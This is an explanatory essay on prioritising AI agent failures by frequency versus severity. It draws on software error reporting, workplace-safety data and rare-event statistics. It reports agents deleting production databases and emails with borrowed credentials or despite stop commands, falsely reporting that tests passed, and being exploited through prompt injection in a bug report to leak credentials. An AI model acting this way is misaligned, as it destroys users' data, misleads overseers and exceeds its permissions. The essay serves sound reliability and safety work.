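# Ranking AI failures by frequency and by severity

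## Frequency, severity and a list of failures to rank

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account, often without a person approving each step. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list writing research reports, making online purchases and developing software as typical agent tasks. They also call today's agents unreliable because agents fail to follow instructions and attackers can trick them.

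A company whose agent does a million tasks a month will see thousands of failures, ranging from a document saved in the wrong format to a deleted database. Engineers can't repair them all, because each repair means finding the cause, changing the agent's instructions, tools or permissions, and checking that the change hasn't broken something else. So someone has to rank the failures to decide which to repair first.

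The simplest way to rank failures is to count them. The team keeps a trace of every task, which is the full record of the instructions, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. A person or another model reads the traces and labels what went wrong, such as an agent telling the user that all tests passed when three had failed. Each label is for one failure mode, which is a distinct way a system goes wrong, so "wrong file format" is one failure mode even if 20,000 users run into it. The team counts the failures under each label and starts with the most common.

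Engineers and security teams have other ways of deciding what to fix. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list possible failures with their effects and rate them before they happen. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A red team is a group of people or models who attack a system to find its failures. An incident database collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm.

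All four include failures that hardly ever happen, which ranking by frequency puts at the bottom of the list. With agents, some of those failures are very damaging.

### What agents have destroyed and leaked

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it hit a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting some stored data, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

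The severity of this failure is harder to judge. Crane described rental firms that could not find the records of people arriving to pick up their cars. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary that puts the outage at 30 hours and lists "significant data loss". But Railway recovered the data, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported on its blog that the customer was running again with all of it. He explained that the deletion went through so easily because Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made from its dashboard, but gave no such window to programs that sent the same command directly. Railway has since given programs the 48 hours too.

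Agents can also give attackers a way to steal secrets. In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up a model to sort the reports that users file on its public code repository, and let the model run shell commands. Anybody could file a report and hide instructions in it to make the model act for them, an attack called prompt injection. Security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw on 1 January 2026. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company did not deal with Khan's warning until he went public on 9 February, and then, while replacing the exposed credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left a live one in place. On 17 February somebody used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours.

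The alteration only installed another, harmless program on users' machines, and Cline rated the actual impact as low. But the intruder chose that program, and could have put almost anything in a package published under the company's name.

The third case had no attacker. In March 2026 Meta confirmed that an engineer had followed faulty advice from an internal agent and exposed sensitive company and user data to other employees. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reported that the exposure lasted about two hours and set off an internal "Sev-1" alert. Because a person carried out the steps the agent proposed, a team that looked only for harmful tool calls by the agent could have missed the failure.

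Smaller cases of deletion have occurred all year. In February an agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who had told it to take no action without her approval. It kept going while she sent stop commands from her phone, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent goes off script*. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that a coding agent wiped the production database of DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The hosting provider restored the data within 24 hours. In September an AI allegedly deleted a developer's files, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. In November an AI asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI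 tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

Not every such story holds up, which is why the usual definition of an incident includes the word "alleged". In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a television show weeks before release. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and instead blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. An outsider cannot tell which account is right without the trace.

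In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed accidents in which models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes these incidents.

### From a list of accidents to a ranking

These cases show that agents do destroy data and expose secrets in ordinary use, but not how often. A news report of one deleted database doesn't include the number of databases that other agents worked on that week without harming them.

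Frequency is how often a failure mode occurs per task or per unit of time. To calculate it, a team needs the number of failures and the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Exposure is easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent sends 20 confidential emails to the wrong person in a month of a million tasks, which is one failure in 50,000 tasks. If only one task in ten involves sending an email, the rate among those tasks is one in 5,000. The second rate predicts how often the mistake will happen if the company starts using the agent mainly for correspondence.

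Public data on agents mostly lack any measure of exposure. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users didn't share, or doing related things such as ignoring direct instructions. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, some of which ended in lost files. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Growing use might explain it, but without the number of tasks agents carried out each month, nobody can tell whether they were behaving worse or doing more work.

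A company that runs its own agent can measure how often failures happen much better, because it has a trace for every task, including the ones that went well.

Severity is how much harm a failure does when it occurs. It depends on the surroundings as much as on the agent. The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club made much the same mistake, and in both cases a hosting provider could restore the data. Had no copy survived, the same command would have done far more damage. Any severity rating therefore depends largely on what share of an agent's actions can't be undone. A team may want to treat "deletes a database that has a usable backup" and "deletes a database that has none" as separate failure modes, since a single number wouldn't describe either one well.

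A near miss is a failure that does no harm, either because something stopped it or because of luck. If an agent issues a command to delete a database and a confirmation prompt stops it, that is a near miss. Cline's case was almost one too, because the intruder got in but then did almost nothing. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting near misses alongside accidents, and investigators use both to look for causes. AI terminology is less settled. Ezell and colleagues adopt the OECD definition, which restricts "incident" to events that led to harm and uses "hazard" for those that could plausibly have led to it. Other definitions of "incident" include near misses.

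Frequency and severity combine into a single figure, the expected loss:

expected loss = frequency × average loss per occurrence

If a failure happens 20 times a month and costs $10,000 on average, the expected loss is $200,000 a month. The formula is useful because it puts a common nuisance and a rare disaster on the same scale, but somebody has to express both harms in money.

### Six failures at an imaginary company

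An imaginary company runs a coding and office agent on 1,000,000 tasks a month. All the figures in the table are invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Failure mode | Cases a month | Average loss per case | Expected loss a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong file format | 20,000 | $2 | $40,000 |
| Unfinished task | 8,000 | $10 | $80,000 |
| False report that tests passed | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 |
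| Confidential email to the wrong person | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Unrecoverable deletion of a production database | 0.5 (one every two months) | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Credential theft by prompt injection | none seen in the first million tasks | about $2,000,000 | unknown |

The small losses are mostly people's time. A user who gets the wrong file format converts the file or asks again, and a user with an unfinished task has to finish it. A false report that tests passed does more harm because broken code moves to the next stage and an engineer has to trace the fault later. The deletion is worse than what happened at PocketOS because here nobody gets the data back.

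Apart from credential theft, the failures ranked by count, from highest to lowest, are wrong file format, unfinished tasks, false test reports, misdirected emails and the deleted database. Ranking these five by expected loss exactly reverses the order, with the deleted database first and wrong file format last.

The reversal happens because, at every step down the table, the loss per case grows by a larger factor than the number of cases shrinks. Unfinished tasks are 2.5 times rarer than wrong file formats, but each causes five times the loss, so their expected loss is double. The margin is smaller between false test reports and misdirected emails, where the number of cases falls 50-fold and the loss per case rises about 67-fold. Deletions are 40 times rarer than misdirected emails, but each causes 100 times the loss.

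A real company's failures may not follow this pattern, since plenty are both rare and trivial, and a common one can be costly. The order also depends on guesses about severity. If a misdirected email cost $5,000 on average instead of $10,000, its expected loss would be $100,000 and it would rank below false test reports. The deletion, however, would still rank first if its cost fell by half.

The $500,000 monthly loss from deletions is a long-run average. In any given month, the company loses either nothing to deletions or $1 million, or more if there are two or more deletions. A team with only one month of traces may well find no deletions and enter a frequency of zero in the table, when the true rate is one every two months.

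The team has a rough idea of what a credential theft would cost, about $2,000,000, but no cases from which to calculate a frequency. Estimating the rate of a failure that nobody has yet seen requires separate methods, but we can use the formula to see how its rank depends on that rate. If credential theft happened once every four months, its expected loss would be $500,000 a month, level with the deleted database at the top of the list. If it happened once every 50 months, its expected loss would be $40,000 a month, level with wrong file formats at the bottom. Seeing no thefts in the first month is compatible with either rate.

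## Ranking by count, and what it leaves unfixed

People who build products on language models call the counting method "error analysis". Husain and Shankar (2025) consider it the most important part of evaluating such a product in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*. They revised their guide in September 2026, so it gives a fair picture of how teams learn the method now.

### How error analysis works

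The team collects traces of real use, or generates artificial ones if the product has no users yet. Someone who knows the subject reads the traces and writes a free-form note about whatever went wrong. Husain and Shankar want one person to have the final say on these notes and to read at least 30 traces before looking at a model's suggestions.

They advise beginners to note only the first failure in each trace, because an early mistake often causes later ones. If an agent opens the wrong spreadsheet, it will then calculate the wrong totals and put them in a report. Counting that as three failures would exaggerate the problem.

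The reader then sorts the notes into categories and counts the failures in each. A model can help with the sorting and search the remaining traces for similar failures, which the reader accepts or rejects. The reader stops when new traces no longer add failure modes or change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces.

A varied pool is useful for discovering what goes wrong but less useful for measuring how often, since a model searching for date errors will find a lot of them. To measure frequencies, a team also needs a random sample.

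Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes how Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment rental business, ranked its assistant's failures by count. The team put each conversation in a spreadsheet row, wrote notes, had a model draft the categories, and counted the problems in each. Three categories made up over 60% of all problems: awkward or forgetful conversation, failure to pass the user on to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant got dates wrong 66% of the time when users asked for something like a tour "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for these cases, and the assistant's success rate with dates rose from 33% to 95%.

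Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has long taught the method, argues for looking at the largest categories first because fixing a category removes at most that category's share of the errors. Suppose a program that recognises cats in pictures is wrong 10% of the time, and 5% of its mistakes involve pictures of dogs. A perfect fix for dogs would only lower the error rate to 9.5%. If dogs made up half the mistakes, the same fix could lower it to 5%.

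Ng applies the method to agents in a letter, *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*. His example is an agent that composes search queries, runs them, chooses sources and writes a research report. When the reports are poor, he recommends reading the output of every step to see which step most often does materially worse than a human would. A handful of traces is enough to start with, and a mature team might end up with thousands.

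Ng's ceiling is the most errors a repair can remove. At the imaginary company, wrong file formats make up 69% of the known failures, so repairing them could remove up to 69%. Database deletions make up about 0.002%, and an engineer who went by this figure alone would never fix the cause.

### Where severity drops out

Husain and Shankar's procedure has no step for rating how bad each failure is. Langfuse, a company that makes software for recording and studying traces, also leaves this step out of its procedure. Its *Error analysis* instructs readers to calculate failure rates that "tell you which categories matter most". skills.sh's *Error Analysis* (2026), a set of instructions a coding agent can load to guide its user through the work, likewise has the user compute failure rates to decide what to fix.

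Ng comes closest, because "materially worse" excludes trivial faults. But a badly chosen source and a deleted database would both meet that standard, and each would add one to its category's count.

Husain also prefers pass or fail to a five-point scale. He argues that reviewers struggle to tell a 3 from a 4, and that businesses using such scales end up asking where to draw the line anyway. This is sensible advice for deciding whether an answer was good enough, but a pass or fail label doesn't show the size of the harm. A team that wants to record that has to add another column to the spreadsheet.

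Noting only the first failure can also hide severity. At PocketOS, the agent hit a credential problem first and deleted the database later. A reader who followed the advice strictly might file that trace under "credential problems" with dozens of harmless ones. Husain and Shankar do let readers label every independent failure if they have time, and it's hard to imagine anyone ignoring a deleted database. The bigger problem is that a trace like this will almost never be among the hundred.

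### Windows Error Reporting

Microsoft began ranking failures by count in 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the first ten years of the company's Windows Error Reporting service, which ran on about a billion computers.

When a program crashes or freezes, Windows sends Microsoft a report if the user agrees. Microsoft sorts the reports into "buckets", each of which should hold all the reports from one bug. Most reports contain little more than the name of a bucket, so they only raise its count by one. Programmers rank the buckets by count and start with the largest.

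The team's motto, "data not decibels", meant that programmers should fix the bugs that affect the most users rather than the ones the loudest customers complain about. Reports were spread unevenly across the buckets. For Microsoft Word, 0.057% of the buckets received a quarter of all reports, while 91.7% of the buckets shared the last quarter. Fixing the bugs behind the few largest buckets could therefore prevent crashes for many people.

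It helped programmers fix some 5,000 bugs in test releases of Windows Vista that earlier automated checks had not caught. In the products that Glerum and colleagues examined, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug that came through the service than one a person had reported directly. Glerum and colleagues attribute this to the service's reports, which record what was happening inside the computer, while people can only describe what they saw.

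By 2009 the service used about 500 rules to sort reports into buckets, and its engineers added roughly one a week. The ranking depends on how reports are sorted. If the imaginary company divided "wrong file format" into ten categories, one for each format, and the 20,000 cases fell evenly among them, each category would have 2,000 cases. Unfinished tasks, with 8,000, would then move to the top of the list even though the agent had not changed.

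The ranking also depends on what the team counts. During a malware outbreak in 2007, a single computer sent Microsoft 27,000 reports. An agent that retries a failing command all night could similarly inflate a company's error count, so it may be better to count affected tasks or users than error messages.

Windows sends a report when a program crashes, when it stops responding for five seconds, when an installation fails, or when a few other events it can detect occur. If a program saves the wrong figure but keeps running, Windows sends no report unless a programmer has written a check for that mistake. According to a later version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, programmers heard about an unresolved bug only after enough reports of it had come in.

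Ranking by count is a reasonable way to treat crashes. Most crashes do about the same harm whichever bug causes them, because the user loses a few minutes and perhaps some unsaved work. When severity varies so little, the bug with the most reports also does the most harm, and nobody needs to rate severity separately. In the imaginary company's table, however, losses run from $2 to $2,000,000 per case.

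### The case for counting

Counting failures takes little effort. One person can read a hundred traces in a few days without a theory of what might go wrong. The team at Nurture Boss found enough failures to keep it busy with fixes for several weeks.

The counts also come from reading traces of what the agent did, which helps a team avoid working on failures its agent can't cause. A team that ranks failures by how much they worry people could easily spend a month guarding against deleted databases because PocketOS was in the news, even though its own agent can't access a database.

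A third advantage is that the team can tell whether a repair worked. If a new instruction halves the number of wrong file formats, the company will know within a day, because it normally sees more than 600 a day. It will take years to be sure that a new safeguard has halved the number of deleted databases from one every two months to one every four. Common failures also give the team plenty of examples to study when looking for the cause. Glerum and colleagues mention a team that collected 100,000 memory records from a single bucket to work out why its program kept freezing.

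Common failures may also do more harm than they seem to. The $2 loss for a wrong file format covers the user's time but not the users who get fed up and leave. Suppose one wrong format in a thousand costs the company a customer worth $5,000. The company would then lose 20 customers a month, worth $100,000, which would raise the expected loss from wrong formats from $40,000 to $140,000. Wrong formats would move from last to fourth among the five known failures, ahead of unfinished tasks and just behind false test reports at $150,000. The claim that counting gives the wrong order therefore depends on the small losses really being small.

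### What fixing the commonest failures leaves

Using the table's original figures, the company averages 29,020.5 known failures a month, which cost it $970,000. If engineers completely fix wrong file formats and unfinished tasks, they remove 28,000 failures (96%) but reduce the expected loss by $120,000 (12%).

A chart of failures per month would show a large drop. Fixing false test reports as well would bring the drop to 99.9% of known failures, but the remaining 20.5 failures a month would still cost $700,000, or 72% of the original loss. These figures exclude credential theft, whose frequency the company doesn't know.

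Glerum and colleagues point out that once programmers fix the most frequent errors, the remaining ones rise to the top of the list. So a team that works down the list will eventually reach the deleted databases. Its losses in the meantime depend on how long the repairs take. Suppose the company can fix one failure mode a month, and every fix works perfectly.

| Repairs finished | Monthly loss, commonest first | Monthly loss, costliest first |
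|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $970,000 | $970,000 |
| 1 | $930,000 | $470,000 |
| 2 | $850,000 | $270,000 |
| 3 | $700,000 | $120,000 |
| 4 | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $0 |

Over the five months, fixing the most common failure first costs $3,950,000, while fixing the most expensive first costs $1,870,000. The engineers and the five repairs are the same in both cases, so the difference of about $2.1 million comes only from the order. In practice the gap may be wider, because every new model and feature brings new common failures, which go to the top of the list and might keep the deleted databases at the bottom for years.

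All this assumes that the team knows about the rare failures. If it relies on a random sample of 100 traces, it probably won't. Such a sample would contain about three failures on average, two of them wrong file formats. The chance that it contains a confidential email sent to the wrong person is about one in 500, and the chance that it contains a deleted database is one in 20,000. A team that read 100 new traces every week would wait nearly ten years, on average, to find one such email.

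Reading only traces from tasks in which something went wrong would raise the chance of finding a misdirected email, but only to about 7% in a sample of 100. The later discussion of rare failures covers how large the sample would need to be.

A team doesn't need a sample to learn about a deleted production database, because someone will call to report it. Misdirected emails are more worrying, because the sender may never notice and the recipient may never mention it. A company could send 20 of them every month, at a cost of $200,000, while a team that read its traces every week reported only that file formats were improving.

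Rare failures are also a problem when the team wants an automatic check. According to hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025), using a model to grade traces takes more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so teams should save it for failures that persist. If the team wanted 50 of those examples to be real deletions, it would have to wait 100 months. It could write artificial examples instead, but the same page recommends simple checks in code wherever they are enough, and for deletions they often are. A rule that stops the agent from deleting a database until a person confirms it needs no examples. Some of the worst failures may therefore be among the easiest to prevent, but a ranking by count doesn't show which ones.

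### Adams's faults

Engineers knew long before language models that a few faults cause most failures. A fault here is a defect in the program, and a failure is an instance of a user running into it. Ed Adams of IBM published figures on this in 1984, after studying the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures, which are averages over the nine products.

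| Average time before one user meets the fault | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most common groups cause 53.7% of the failures with 1.4% of the faults. All nine products had much the same distribution, which Cobb and Mills found remarkable because the products were so different.

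Cobb and Mills used these figures to argue for something close to ranking by count. Testers who try to exercise every path through a program are as likely to find a rare fault as a common one, so they spend most of their effort on faults that few users will meet. Testers who use the program the way its users do will find the common faults first. Cobb and Mills calculated that testing this way is 21 times more effective at lengthening the time between failures. They also report that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else, which is another reason not to rush repairs for faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years.

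This argument is hard to dispute as a claim about the number of failures, but the data don't include severity, so we can't use them to find which faults did the most damage. We can use them to work out how much worse a rare failure must be to deserve priority. One of the most common faults causes about 3,000 times as many failures as one of the rarest, so the rare one matters more only if each of its failures does over 3,000 times as much harm. A difference that large would be unusual among crashes, but not necessarily among agent failures. In the imaginary company's table, wrong file formats are 40,000 times as common as deletions, but each deletion does 500,000 times as much harm.

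"Once in 5,000 years" is the rate for one user. If 10,000 people use the product, someone will encounter the fault about twice a year. Similarly, an agent that carries out a million tasks a month has far more chances to go wrong than any single user would give it.

Rare failures can also add up without any of them standing out. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* describes errors that emerge only after release as individually unlikely but often frequent in combination. Its modelling suggests that developers would have to test for more than half of a system's useful life to discover even a third of its errors. Suppose an agent could cause 60 different kinds of disaster, each about once in five years. A company using it would have a disaster every month on average, but a table of counts for the year would be almost all zeros and ones.

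### Does fixing small failures prevent large ones?

Someone who ranks by count might answer that none of this matters much, because fixing the small failures will also prevent the large ones. Workplace safety researchers have argued about this idea since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many took it to mean that eliminating the accidents at the bottom would also prevent the major injury.

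*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates the claim that small accidents far outnumber large ones from the claim that both have similar causes. Only the claim about causes matters for deciding what to fix. The imaginary company has 40,000 wrong file formats for every deleted database, which fits the first claim, but it doesn't follow that fixing the formats would prevent any deletions.

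Critics have attacked both claims. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio. Fred Manuele, a safety specialist, argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning from smaller accidents. Yorio and Moore reported that some researchers had found the same causes behind minor and severe accidents, while others had found different ones.

Mines provide some of the best data. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) used data from 2000 to 2012 on 27,466 American mines to test whether a mine's lesser accidents in one year predicted a fatal accident in the next. At first sight, each injury that led to time off or restricted duties raised the probability of a fatal accident by 10%, and each injury that needed medical treatment but no time off raised it by 19%.

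But a large mine has more of every kind of accident than a small one because more people work there. When Moore and colleagues adjusted for hours worked, both effects fell to about 1% and were no longer statistically significant. They caution that the adjustment may have hidden part of a real effect, because hours and injuries rise together. So the true effects are probably between the two sets of figures.

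Two kinds of event still predicted deaths after the adjustment. Each permanently disabling injury raised the probability of a death by 37%, and each near miss raised it by 2%. The near misses were dangerous events that American mines have to report even when nobody gets hurt, such as fires, explosions and unplanned roof falls. Any of these could easily have killed someone, and roof falls made up 73% of them.

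The main causes of minor injuries also differed from the main causes of death. Handling materials, which includes lifting and carrying, caused about a third of the minor injuries, more than anything else. It wasn't among the ten leading causes of death, so it accounted for at most 1.3% of deaths, the share of the tenth cause. Powered vehicles and conveyors, which the mining statistics call powered haulage, caused 29% of the deaths but under 6% of the injuries that needed treatment without time off. A mine that ranked its injuries by count would buy lifting equipment before it looked at its trucks. That would make some sense, because handling materials also caused 46% of permanent disabilities, but it wouldn't save many lives.

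Construction companies commonly judge safety by the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, worked with ten construction companies to analyse 17 years of data on this rate and found no discernible association with deaths. This is more consistent with the results from the mines than it may seem, because the rate already accounts for hours worked, and once Moore and colleagues accounted for hours, they too could learn little about deaths from ordinary injuries.

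Hallowell and colleagues also found that changes in the rate are mostly due to chance. If a company has one injury in 200,000 hours, its true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.18 to 5.66. Two injuries in the next 200,000 hours would double the recorded rate, but would not be evidence that the workplace had become more dangerous.

National figures show a similar split. The American injury rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, yet 5,190 people died at work that year, the most in eight years. The comparison is loose because it sets a rate against a count of deaths, and more people were working in 2016. Still, if preventing small injuries reliably prevented deaths, deaths would likely have fallen a long way.

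### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that operators had overfilled a distillation tower while starting up part of the plant. A faulty instrument showed the liquid level below nine feet and falling when it was rising towards 158 feet. Flammable liquid overflowed into a disposal drum that opened into the air, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the top in under two minutes. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The people who died were in or near work trailers placed too close to the unit.

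BP's managers had been trying to make the refinery safer since 2002, but they concentrated on personal accidents such as slips, falls and collisions while the safety of the plant itself got worse. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that executives had relied too much on injury statistics. BP commissioned a review by a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel likewise found that BP had mistaken its greatly improved injury rates for a sign that its refineries were under control, as Uchenna Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

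Nobody should have expected otherwise. Handrails and careful driving prevent falls and collisions, and they do nothing to stop a tower from overflowing.

Some earlier, smaller events did share a cause with the explosion. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same drum on eight known occasions, and the refinery investigated only three. In almost every start-up since 2000, the liquid level in the tower had risen too high or swung wildly, and BP investigated none of these incidents. If the refinery had treated a high liquid level as a failure worth fixing, it might well have prevented the disaster. But the high levels in those start-ups had injured nobody, so they never appeared in the injury statistics.

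The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that a long time without an accident doesn't necessarily mean all is well, and may make people complacent. The imaginary company could become complacent too after two or three months with no deleted database.

### Which small agent failures share a cause with large ones

Fixing small failures prevents large ones when both have the same cause and the repair removes that cause. For an agent, the practical test is whether the repair for the common failure would have stopped the rare one.

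An agent may save files in the wrong format because its instructions don't mention which one the company uses. An engineer can fix that by adding a line, but the fix has no effect on databases. Alternatively, the user may have named a format and the agent lost track of it during a long task. An agent that forgets "save this as a spreadsheet" may also forget "don't delete anything without asking me", which is close to what happened to Summer Yue's emails. Making the agent keep to its instructions throughout a long task could reduce both failures. The two kinds of wrong format look identical in a table of counts, so an engineer has to read the traces to tell them apart.

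False test reports are a stronger candidate. An agent that says the tests passed when they didn't might also say it has made a backup when it hasn't, leading a person to approve a deletion that nobody can undo. If some of the deletions happen this way, fixing false reports is worth more than the $150,000 a month in the table.

Credential theft by prompt injection has less in common with the everyday failures. It needs an attacker, who can search for an input that works and reuse it. An agent could produce perfect spreadsheets all year and still obey a malicious instruction in a bug report. Tighter permissions would help against both theft and accidental deletion, but an engineer fixing a file format would have no reason to tighten them.

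The most useful warnings may be in traces that nobody would label as failures. The agent at PocketOS found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it. If an agent had done the same thing to finish a harmless job, the user would have been pleased and a reader would have marked the trace as a pass. That trace would still have been a warning, like a high liquid level in the tower. To find such cases, a team also has to search its successful tasks, for instance for every time the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the job.

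## Estimating how often a rare failure happens

The imaginary company can't yet rank credential theft because it saw no thefts in its first million tasks, so it has no frequency to put in the formula.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues expect that behaviour developers never saw in testing will become prominent after release, simply because people use the models so much.

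### The rule of three

Suppose every task has the same probability p of ending in a theft. Suppose also that the tasks are independent, so a theft during one makes a theft during another neither more nor less likely. The probability of completing n tasks without a theft is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

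(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

For the company, n is a million, so the rate could still be as high as three thefts per million tasks. At $2,000,000 each, the expected loss is between $0 and $6,000,000 a month. The top of that range is about six times the cost of all the known failures combined.

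More clean months would narrow the range, but slowly. The upper bound would fall to the $500,000 that deleted databases cost after 12 million clean tasks, or a year's worth. It would fall to the $40,000 that wrong file formats cost after 150 million, or twelve and a half years' worth.

The rule also assumes that the company would notice every theft. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to six per million tasks, or $12 million a month. Thieves have good reason to hide, so this correction may be large.

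By the same arithmetic, a team that knows a failure's rate, p, must check about 3/p tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. That is about 150,000 tasks for misdirected emails, which happen once in 50,000 tasks, and about six million for database deletions, which happen once in two million.

The rate is also uncertain after a single observed failure. If the company's first million tasks included one deletion, the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate would be about 4.7 per million tasks, and the expected loss could be as high as $4.7 million a month.

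Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give an example from computer security in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through running time. In 2,000 attempts, both the original and the retrained model typically made no mistakes. By the rule of three, either model could still fail as often as once in about 670 attempts, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. Showing that it had took a few hundred thousand attempts.

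### Failures of kinds nobody has seen

The rule of three needs a named failure. A team also wants to know how much is missing from its list altogether. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out an estimate for this while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*:

share of tasks with failures of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ tasks observed

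If a kind of failure occurs in a share p of tasks, the chance that it appears exactly once in n tasks is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p × (1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost the same as p × (1 − p)^n, the failure's share of tasks multiplied by the chance that it hasn't appeared yet. Adding this up over every kind of failure gives the formula. The team doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is, but the tasks must be independent and the mix of failures must stay the same.

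Suppose the company reads 10,000 random traces and finds 12 kinds of failure that appear once each. By the Good–Turing estimate, 12/10,000, or 0.12%, of tasks have a kind of failure that isn't in the sample. In a month of a million tasks, that implies about 1,200 such failures.

The 1,200 failures can't all be of the same kind. By the rule of three, a kind that never appeared in 10,000 tasks probably occurs fewer than 300 times a month, so the 1,200 must come from at least four kinds and probably many more. The estimate also doesn't include severity. The 1,200 failures would add $2,400 a month to the company's losses if each cost $2, but $1.2 million if one in a thousand were as bad as a deleted database.

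Twelve is a small count, and chance could easily have made it 7 or 18. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces a much looser bound on the estimate's error, which holds for any mix of kinds. With 10,000 tasks and 95% confidence, the bound is about five percentage points, too large to be useful for an estimate of 0.12%. Lowering it to 0.12 percentage points would take about 18 million tasks. The real error is usually far smaller than the bound, though the team can't prove it.

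Software testers have used the estimate for fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are left to find. A "species" might be one path that an input takes through the program's code. If the fuzzer has found no vulnerability so far, an input that exposes one must belong to a new species. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it exposes a vulnerability. Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. Their errors were reasonably small and shrank as the number of inputs grew.

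An agent team could do the same with sequences of tool calls. If 50 sequences appear exactly once in 10,000 tasks, about 0.5% of future tasks will involve a sequence that nobody has seen. That figure would be an upper bound on the rate of credential theft only if theft requires a new sequence. It may not, because an agent can steal a password by reading a file and then sending a web request, which is also a sequence it may use in ordinary work.

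The estimate can be badly wrong when earlier results affect which tests are run next. Many fuzzers make new inputs by altering old ones that reached new code, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) found that estimators that ignore this increase greatly underestimate the risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop a test that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

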